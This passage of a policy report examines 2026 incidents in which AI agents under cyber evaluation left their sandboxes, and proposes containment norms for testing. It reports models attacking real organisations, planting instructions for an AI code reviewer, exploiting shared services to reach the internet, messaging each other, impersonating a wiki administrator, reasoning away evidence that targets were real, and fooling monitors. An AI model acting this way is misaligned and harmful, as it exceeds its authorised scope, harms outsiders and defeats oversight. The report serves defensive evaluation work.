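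Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a staged AI agent, though many human developers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a proper contest would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. That reasoning assumes that the attack was part of the contest.

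Every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The AISI team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish a task, but it didn't have the training records to check.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's replays, covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs, and tried to plant instructions for an AI code reviewer in five of them. Anthropic judged the worst run about as serious as the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

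Anthropic had already examined that earlier incident in a similar way, rerunning the model from chosen points with edited evidence. In September, Anthropic reported that clearer evidence of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident, so the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly.

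In the September assessment, Anthropic also backed away from its earlier view that its incidents were closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran that transcript. Opus 4.7 did better. It had assumed that the real company was in scope, and it became significantly less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

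Opus 4.7's response is consistent with the effect of AISI's "DO NOT ATTACK" section. Evaluators have good reason to spell out what an agent must leave alone, and little reason to expect it to stop by itself when it discovers that a target is real.

### Better training or better detection?

Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' simulations. Anthropic built a flawed capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope. On this task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

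AISI's larger experiment put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, and each model attempted each challenge two to five times. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and AISI recorded how often the model went on to attack an outsider. The results of the models' commands were fabricated, and AISI also searched the models' reasoning for statements saying so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
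|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a limit on length before they finished.

Anthropic has some evidence that training explains the improvement. More training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a test the company had kept separate from training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of any production model in that test. AISI's evidence suggests that the models' awareness of being tested explains it. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi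 and colleagues say that this difference alone could account for the improvement, as it does in the invented example.

Both explanations could be partly right. The newer models have probably improved, but nobody can yet say by how much. Anthropic's 30% may exaggerate the danger, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge for the same reason. Its attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not it believed the targets were real, but they don't show how often it would attack a target it thought was real.

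### The cost of a convincing simulation

Testers could try to prevent evaluation awareness by building simulations too realistic to detect, but a model that has met many realistic fakes has some reason to treat the next realistic target as another fake. Mythos 5 occasionally reasoned this way. It took agreement between separate websites on the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation, although such agreement is evidence that the websites are real.

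Models sometimes mistake ordinary work for a simulation as well. OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. They recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour seriously even when the model says nothing around it is real.

Simulations could plausibly teach models to doubt that what they see is real, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found examples in training runs, but if the training environments were directly rewarding the habit, these should have become more common as training went on, and they did not.

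A false statement from the evaluator is a more immediate problem. Nobody intended to deceive the models in Anthropic's incidents, but the false assurance in their prompts gave them a reason to dismiss signs that the environment was real. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. The false belief can also mislead the people or software monitoring a model. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

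Telling a model that a real network is simulated is more dangerous to outsiders than telling it that a simulation is real, because even a model that tries to avoid harm may then attack someone. Telling a model that a simulation is real puts no outsiders in danger from that test, although repeated use may teach models to distrust such statements. Evaluators could reasonably make it a rule to check that nothing a model can reach is real before telling it so.

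Accurate prompts would not have been enough at AISI. Mythos 5 concluded on its own that everything it could reach was simulated, although AISI's standing instructions described a capture-the-flag contest and made no such claim.

### Which tests need a live connection?

Most capability tests can probably run without a live internet connection. When an agent has to break into a machine on a private network, the target is already inside the test environment. An evaluator can also extend the time limit or add simulated defenders without connecting to the internet. An agent that needs to download software may manage with a local copy, which is one of several technical substitutes for live access.

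AISI's practice suggests it has come to a similar view. According to Anthropic, internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the July incident but no longer is.

The case for live access is strongest when the skill being tested depends on the internet itself, such as getting past a website's sign-up checks or deceiving a stranger. Mythos 5 created working accounts on a real site in July, and a simulated site might not have shown whether it could. But the real companies and people who make such a test more realistic are also the ones it harms, and they have not agreed to take part.

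The case for a live connection is weaker for behaviour tests, because an evaluator testing whether a model will attack outsiders would be giving it real outsiders to attack. The 2025 joint exercise used wholly synthetic tools. AISI and its partners said this made the test somewhat less realistic but helped avoid unexpected effects on the real world. AISI made the same choice in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), where it simulated every action.

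Evaluators can also learn how agents behave by watching them do real work. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying conduct appeared only after Anthropic began using the model internally under monitoring. It argues that developers should rely more on staged release and close monitoring, and less on pre-release tests. In real use, a model has less reason to suspect a test, and its safeguards can stay on. But evaluators get this evidence only after people have started to depend on the model. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, which was too short to examine the long, networked runs that worried the company most.

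## How can a realistic test be kept from harming outsiders?

Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that researchers consider the methods for containing a dangerous test largely understood, but that cost and competitive pressure can discourage companies from using them. Before July 2026, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A good norm would require several layers, so that outsiders stay safe when one fails.

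### Before the test

The evaluator should start with threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong and who could be harmed. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, lists this first among the key actions in *Securing AI testing environments*. The agency asks organisations to identify how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

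Even routine parts of the test environment need this scrutiny. OpenAI tried to reduce its agents' outside access by giving them an internal service for downloading software, so that they would not have to contact public download sites directly. The service instead became their main route to the internet. Threat models also go out of date, as AISI's did, so evaluators should redo them for each new AI model.

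Next, the evaluator states the scope of the test in the prompt. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to include the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. They should phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

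In two of the 2026 cases, a model attacked a real organisation that shared its fictional target's name. Evaluators can avoid this by using web addresses that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. A model may take such an address as a sign of a test, so an evaluator who wants a more natural name could register it first.

A written scope cannot be the only protection. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts, and in AISI's replays, an explicit prohibition stopped most but not all of Mythos 5's attacks.

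The evaluator also has to check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. Impossible tasks caused trouble at OpenAI two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. After a long search for another solution, it tried to break into the software service. Four days later, an agent that could not obtain a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it, which led to the first message board.

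Faulty tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, even if it is too hard for the model. Where a solution exists, the evaluator can run it from start to finish in the environment the agent will use.

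Some tasks have no known solution, and the agent will fail at others, so it needs a safe way to report that it is stuck and end the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names difficult tasks without such an exit as a cause of the incident. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic's August list of practices for evaluators does not include an exit, but one would be easy to add.

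Finally, the evaluator has to verify every path from the test environment to the outside world by trying to reach the internet from the machines where the agent's commands will run and through every service the agent can use. Reading the configuration is not enough, because a setting may not do what its author thinks. Anthropic asks for this verification before every evaluation and by default permits only one outside connection, to the servers that run the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment so the agent cannot take them.

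Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Because this test is itself dangerous, Anthropic asks for close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first. A capable model may find flaws that the staff have missed, as OpenAI's agents did. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the sandbox will hold over thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends probing at length.

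### During the test

During the test, the agent should have only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its software service. Agents used it to leave each other messages, which required no hacking, and in June they exploited a flaw in the service to give the shared login administrator access. Separate logins that could only download would have made both the messaging and the exploit harder.

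Logins and keys should also expire quickly. ASD recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke immediately, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. This mainly protects the evaluator's systems. It would not have helped with the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an OpenAI agent found in a public dataset and shared with the other agents.

A person or program must monitor the agent as it works. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program trained to recognise suspicious activity, that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any flagged action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful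 automated investigators.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An hour can be too long, because Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in about that time. If an agent has any route to outsiders, blocking the action first is much safer, though it will sometimes interrupt a legitimate run. OpenAI's procedure makes more sense in a well-sealed environment, where an agent would need time to break out.

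OpenAI's rule has the advantage of pausing the test in doubtful cases. Under it, the staff who let the test continue after June's alert would have had to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. All monitoring is imperfect, so a norm should require a sealed environment even when a test is monitored.

*Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can isolate systems when necessary. Rehearsing a shutdown might reveal that the agent keeps running after its target shuts down. The rehearsal should also cover anything the agent may have left outside the test environment, such as accounts, messages or published software, because these remain after the agent stops.

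The evaluator and the developer should agree beforehand on criteria for shutting down a test. Morris reports that OpenAI is considering such criteria for third-party tests. Without them, staff may have to decide in the middle of the night whether to abandon an expensive test shortly before a release.

### After the test

Evaluators need to review transcripts and network records even when a test seems to have gone well. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched more widely. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan.

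An earlier review might have prevented most of the damage. The January incident had the same basic cause as three later ones, which Anthropic found first. If someone had read the January transcript that month, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the connection before April. Better tools make it easier to review transcripts promptly. AISI has released Transect, open-source software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

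Anyone whose systems an agent has entered needs to know quickly, because they may have to change passwords or look for damage. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it identified its first incidents. It also gave the package registry technical traces of the attack that would help the registry's staff search their records. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion. A deadline of a few days after discovery therefore looks achievable.

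The norm would also have to specify whether evaluators must notify a system's owner when the agent intruded but stopped by itself. They probably should, because the owner can judge better than the evaluator whether the intrusion did any harm. Google thought notice was unnecessary in such cases.

A full public account can wait longer. OpenAI published a first statement on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August. Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incidents and withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Publishing early warns other evaluators, but early accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledged when it revised its view of what its models had believed. Evaluators could be expected to publish a short statement early and a detailed report later.

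### Four levels of network access

Network access is the choice that most directly sets realism against safety. An evaluator can choose among roughly four levels.

| Level of access | What the test can still include | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Break-ins on private networks, simulated defenders, long time limits | A flaw in the sandbox or an unnoticed connection lets the agent out |
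| Offline copies of online services | Downloading tools, reading documentation | The copies go out of date, or turn out to have a connection of their own |
| A short list of permitted sites | Current software and information from real sites | The agent misuses a permitted site or reaches other sites through it |
| Live access | Nearly everything a real attacker can use | The agent can attack or deceive anyone online |

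Even when the agent has no internet access, an evaluator can learn a great deal from a simulated network. The main danger is that the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet. OpenAI's experience shows how much a second barrier can help. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. It then tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by exploiting an internal software service that had its own connection. If that service had been offline, the network controls might have contained the agent.

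The software service also shows how a copy can be unsafe. It looked to agents like a local software library, but it could fetch new packages from the internet, and agents learned to make it fetch other things. A safe copy has no outside connection, and staff update it between tests. If it is also read-only and separate for each run, agents can't use it to leave each other messages.

Copies work well for software and documentation, but they can't include strangers or a website's real sign-up checks. An evaluator can instead have another AI model simulate the responses of websites and people, as AISI and Anthropic did in their replays. This puts nothing real at risk, but capable models may notice that the responses are simulated, as GPT-6 Astra usually did.

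A short list of permitted sites restricts where an agent can go but not what it does there. In May, some of OpenAI's agents had web access through a service with central controls. They found six Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a small relay there to forward web requests. A site that only serves pages is therefore safer to permit than one that accepts uploads or runs visitors' code, but the sites most useful to a hacking agent, such as package registries and code-hosting services, usually accept uploads. An evaluator can block uploads at its own end and keep sites that publish solutions to the test off the list.

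Live internet access makes a test most realistic, but it is hard to justify for a model whose behaviour is still unknown. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported in October that the company had since reduced live web access for its own internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. A stray form does far less harm than a break-in, but it still takes up the time of someone who never agreed to be part of a test.

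Evaluators who need real websites and people could recruit organisations and volunteers, then let the agent access only their sites. The volunteers would know to expect something odd, which makes the test somewhat less realistic, but the agent would have no unwitting targets unless it bypassed the access restrictions.

### Where the published practices agree and differ

Four organisations have published practices since the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes in August. AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after finishing what it calls a first phase of work, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. ASD published its guidance on 12 November.

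| | Internet access | Monitoring and stopping | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tighter controls; no longer standard in cyber tests | Monitoring in real time | Its own |
| ASD | Analyse how agents could misuse it, and limit permissions | Monitoring, human oversight and a tested emergency shutdown | Higher-risk cyber tests by any organisation |
| OpenAI | Isolation for higher-risk and untrusted work | Alert within 30 minutes, then up to 30 more before a pause | Its own training and tests that involve tools, for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level |
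| Anthropic | None by default; exceptions case by case | Live monitor that ends the run | Its own cyber tests and those of outside partners |

All four include monitoring and limits on what agents can reach. None treats the model's training as sufficient protection, and ASD explicitly warns against relying solely on built-in safeguards. Anthropic says Claude should behave well when other protections fail, but does not offer this as a reason to have fewer of them.

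Anthropic has the clearest rule on internet access. Its default is no connection, and anyone who wants one must justify it. AISI has moved in the same direction. OpenAI adjusts restrictions to the risk of the work, and says it has designed its network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet. This design addresses the weakness its agents exploited in July.

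Anthropic's default of no access is the best starting point for a shared norm, partly because an auditor can check whether an environment has a connection, whereas deciding whether its controls are tight enough takes judgement. OpenAI's design principle would be a useful addition, since the default fails if a single flaw can undo it.

The practices also differ in what they cover. OpenAI monitors training as well as evaluation, which matters because its agents built their first message board during training. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to its new publication *Managing frontier AI risk*, as described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Anthropic has built a separate classifier for its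 riskier training environments. It also asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices, an important step because all four of its own incidents happened in a contractor's environments.

ASD's guidance could apply to far more organisations, including companies that test agents for use in their own cyber defence. It focuses on tests where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where someone has weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

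### How much can clean runs prove?

An evaluator might hope to earn live access by showing that an agent behaves well. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a single out-of-scope action. If its true rate of such actions is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

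(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If all 122 of the July runs at AISI had been clean, the true rate of runs with an out-of-scope action could still have been 3/122, or about 2.5%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need 30,000 clean runs. Even that rate would be a problem for a large developer, because it would produce about 14 runs with an out-of-scope action over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first search.

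The five models that stayed within scope in AISI's July runs had 44 runs among them, or about nine each, which is too few to show that they rarely leave scope. The shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula shows that nine clean runs are compatible with a model leaving scope up to 28% of the time.

The evaluator has to restart the count of clean runs for each new model, because it may attack outsiders at a very different rate from its predecessor. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so thousands of clean runs with one model would have been a poor guide to another. A major change to the prompt, the tools or the time limit can also change the rate, so the evaluator would have to justify carrying over the old count.

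The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. That assumption fails when agents can find traces of each other's work, as they did at AISI and OpenAI. If agents share everything, their runs are more like one long run than many separate ones.

Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated runs. If runs come in groups of *m*, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent runs, 1 for identical outcomes), then *n* runs provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If AISI's 122 runs had been clean but had come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would have been worth about 22 independent runs, and the true rate could have been nearly 14%.

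Nobody knows in advance how correlated the runs will be. A hundred agents may behave perfectly until one leaves a note that others can use. Evaluators can protect independence by giving each run a fresh environment and its own credentials, and by removing any shared service that agents can write to. They can't guarantee independence when agents have live internet access, because they can't wipe the public internet between runs.

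Runs without incident are therefore unlikely to show, on their own, that a new model is safe to connect to the internet. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours of agent time, and testing the next model would take another 300,000. Simulations allow many runs without endangering anyone, but a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would on the real internet.

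Combining several barriers makes a low rate of harm much easier to achieve. Suppose an agent tries to go out of scope in 2.5% of runs, and a network block fails to stop 1 in 100 of those attempts. Outsiders would be exposed in 1 run in 4,000. Adding another barrier that failed equally rarely would reduce this to 1 in 400,000, but only if no single flaw could defeat both. These figures are optimistic, because agents search for flaws and may share what they find. Still, they show why OpenAI concluded that its security controls must be independent of one another.

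### What containment costs

The simplest measures are writing a scope, checking whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, and trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox. Together they might take an afternoon, and they would probably have prevented the incidents in Irregular's test environments, so the effort required is a poor reason to omit them.

Live monitoring is much more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

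Delay may matter more than money. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Many tests and training jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Anthropic briefly stopped its internal cyber tests and suspended external ones on unreleased models until new practices were in place. AISI did not run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, during which the British government had less evidence about what new models could do. A norm so strict that evaluators stopped testing would protect outsiders from the tests but leave them more exposed to harm from released models.

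These precautions are harder for small organizations to take. A large developer can assign a team to build classifiers and attack its own sandboxes, whereas a small non-profit may have only a week or two with a model before its release. A norm could reduce the burden by reserving the most demanding measures for the most dangerous tests, as ASD and Anthropic already do to some extent. Shared tools would also help, and AISI plans to develop technical practices with industry.

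Competition is harder to deal with. A developer that pauses its tests to rebuild its sandboxes gives its rivals time to catch up, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. It has more reason to accept the delay if its rivals must meet the same standard.

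## Should AI companies write the norms themselves?

AI companies run most of the tests and hold the records of what went wrong, so they are well placed to draft the technical parts of a testing norm. But they are poorly placed to decide when outsiders should learn of an accident or what should happen to a company that ignores the norm.

### Knowledge and speed

People writing norms have to anticipate how agents get out of test environments, and in 2026 often only the developers could know. Before July, nobody outside OpenAI could have written a rule about its internal software service, because outsiders could not see how agents were using it. Anthropic likewise found its incidents in its own transcripts.

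Companies can also act quickly. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, and AISI reported its own incident on 3 August. OpenAI published an account of both on 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced new practices by the end of August, whereas the Australian government published its guidance in November. This comparison somewhat favors the companies, because announcing a practice is easier than putting it into effect.

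One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for cases of its own. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. Irregular notified OpenAI within another week, and Meta disclosed its case in early August. Each step seems to have led to the next, although only Anthropic's search is clearly tied to another company's disclosure.

But OpenAI had little room to stay silent, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. When no victim had spoken up, companies were less consistent. Anthropic published its incidents anyway, while Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper asked. According to a September article under Techdirt's *frontier ai* tag, OpenAI seems to have known for months, but not disclosed, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. The agents had posed as an administrator there by registering a nearly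 identical username with one Cyrillic letter.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

The companies already have a body for writing norms together, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers set up in 2023 and fund. Its executive director described it to Congress in June 2026, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*. It has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and a policy against lobbying. The members include all four developers whose models got into outside systems from Irregular's test environments, but not xAI, the maker of Grok, or any Chinese developer.

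The Frontier Model Forum has published several papers relevant to testing. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three jobs for outside assessors. An assessor can check the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum presented these as its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards" and noted that few organisations could do the work rigorously and securely.

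On security, the report says assessors should handle data strictly and offer "sufficient security guarantees" when they receive a model with fewer safeguards. These precautions mainly keep the developer's secrets from leaking through the assessor. Outsiders need protection from the agent itself, and the Forum left secure test environments for dangerous capabilities to future work.

The Frontier Model Forum turned to accidents in May 2026 with *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which distinguishes between continuously exchanging safety information, formally reporting to an authority, and containing an incident. The Forum wants formal reports to cover a precisely defined set of events, with definitions written with help from the companies that would have to report. Near-misses and other early warnings would mostly go through voluntary channels,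 because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones.

That concern is reasonable, but much depends on which definition is chosen. A definition based on harm could class Gemini's intrusions in May as near-misses and let Google decide whether to disclose them. A definition based on unauthorised entry would be just as precise and would require a report.

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary channel has a similar gap. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it was unclear how the agreement was being used in detail. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections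 of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and safety protocols.

An internet connection that a contractor left open does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because the flaw is in the test environment rather than the model. The channel is confidential, so members may have used it to warn each other about such problems. Even so, Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

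The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions and controls that an agent cannot bypass by persuasion, all of which would also help in a test. But the brief concerns agents working for users, and mostly addresses attacks on those agents. It sets aside the risks from people using agents to attack others.

The difference affects what counts as safe. The Forum describes a proposed rule that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The rule stops a malicious email from tricking an agent into sending out its user's files. But a hacking agent tested with an open internet connection and no private data would satisfy the rule and could still attack strangers.

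The Forum does not appear to have published anything on test environments since the July incidents. On 10 September its list of publications showed only one paper since then, on agents and biological tools. In late August, the newest paper from its *AI-Cyber Workstream* was from February. In November the Forum proposed a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), and Anthropic has also drafted a jailbreak severity framework with partner companies. So developers can produce shared norms, but they have mostly worked separately on test environments.

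### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

Two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), its advice on how to make the results of outside testing believable. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports: that a model has a capability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions.

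Subject to security and confidentiality, the evaluator should then disclose:

- what the tasks measure
- the model tested, with its settings, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods used to bring out the model's abilities
- the checks for anything that could distort the score, and how confirmed problems changed it

Such disclosures can considerably change what a score means. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. Apollo Research found no sign that GPT-5.5 was deliberately underperforming, but this result is less reassuring because the model's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 52% of the relevant samples.

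The playbook has no advice on containment. OpenAI did not ask evaluators to check the network, set conditions for stopping a run, or notify anyone whose systems an agent enters. It did discuss several conditions that later contributed to the incidents, but only as problems that could distort scores. It warned that an impossible task makes a model look weaker than it is, and that a browsing agent may find the answer online. In July, impossible tasks and internet access also led agents to attack outsiders.

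Following the playbook could make a test more dangerous. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and recommends the strongest credible setup for capability tests, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. That is good measurement practice, but it gives an agent more time and means to leave its sandbox. OpenAI comes closest to acknowledging this in a footnote, where it says that setups for longer tasks may change the kinds of unintended behaviour that evaluators need to monitor.

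Disclosure would not have revealed the open connections either. An evaluator following the playbook would report the tools it had given the agent, and Irregular and Anthropic both believed their agents had no internet access.

In August, OpenAI recognised the gap and promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Together, these are nearly all the decisions a testing norm would need to cover, except when to tell the public. OpenAI also said it would convene government institutes, independent evaluators and rival developers, and contribute to Irregular's white paper on containment.

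OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that standards should grow out of credible evaluation practice. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn standards into criteria that assessors can check. The playbook shows both the value and the limits of starting from practice. OpenAI knew a great deal about how scores go wrong and gave useful advice on it, but left out a kind of failure that it had not yet had to explain in public.

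### Can companies be trusted to regulate themselves?

Competition gives developers a reason to test quickly and cheaply. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, a member of the Forum, describes a race "being run without rules" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. The usual reply is that a shared norm would bind every competitor equally.

That reply solves only part of the problem. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million and prevents accidents with an expected cost of $3 million, of which $500,000 would fall on the developer and the rest on strangers. The precaution is worth taking, but the developer loses $500,000 by taking it, and would lose as much if every rival took it too. Developers who considered only their own costs would therefore leave it out of their norm.

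Developers also have other motives, including their reputations and the fear of stricter laws. OpenAI, for instance, has accepted the expense of live monitoring. Cheap precautions, such as testing for an open connection, are worth their cost even to a developer that considers only its own interests. An industry norm is most likely to be too weak on expensive measures that mainly benefit outsiders.

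Companies that write the norms would also control what they have to reveal. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests by whether they should be made public, shared with trusted experts or kept private (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of an attack can help criminals or expose the victim.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety claims, accepts that many details are legitimately confidential. It proposes giving auditors secure access to those details, because outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Even when confidentiality justifies limiting what is made public, the developer should not be the only judge of what happened.

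In September 2026, developers committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But access does not guarantee influence. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen when FAR.AI reports a jailbreak, but they dispute its severity, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act.

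Many developers also rely on the same few contractors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (later Irregular) among its outside testers. If developers and a contractor write the containment norm together, they may avoid rules that would show either to be at fault, and they may miss the same problems.

Drafting the norm still requires Irregular's knowledge of how several developers' models behave in its environments. It makes sense for Irregular to help draft the norm and for somebody else to check whether its tests comply. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. A contractor that earns much of its income from building the companies' tests would struggle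 to meet that condition.

The hardest objection to answer is that self-regulation lacks penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks.

A developer can, however, penalise an evaluator that breaks the containment rules in its contract by withholding the next model. Anthropic's August practices could work this way. But no such contract would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running that test itself. An industry norm can therefore impose strict rules on contractors while leaving developers to police themselves. Bad publicity and voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, provide some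 discipline, but neither works well if an accident stays secret.

### Would a shared norm break antitrust law?

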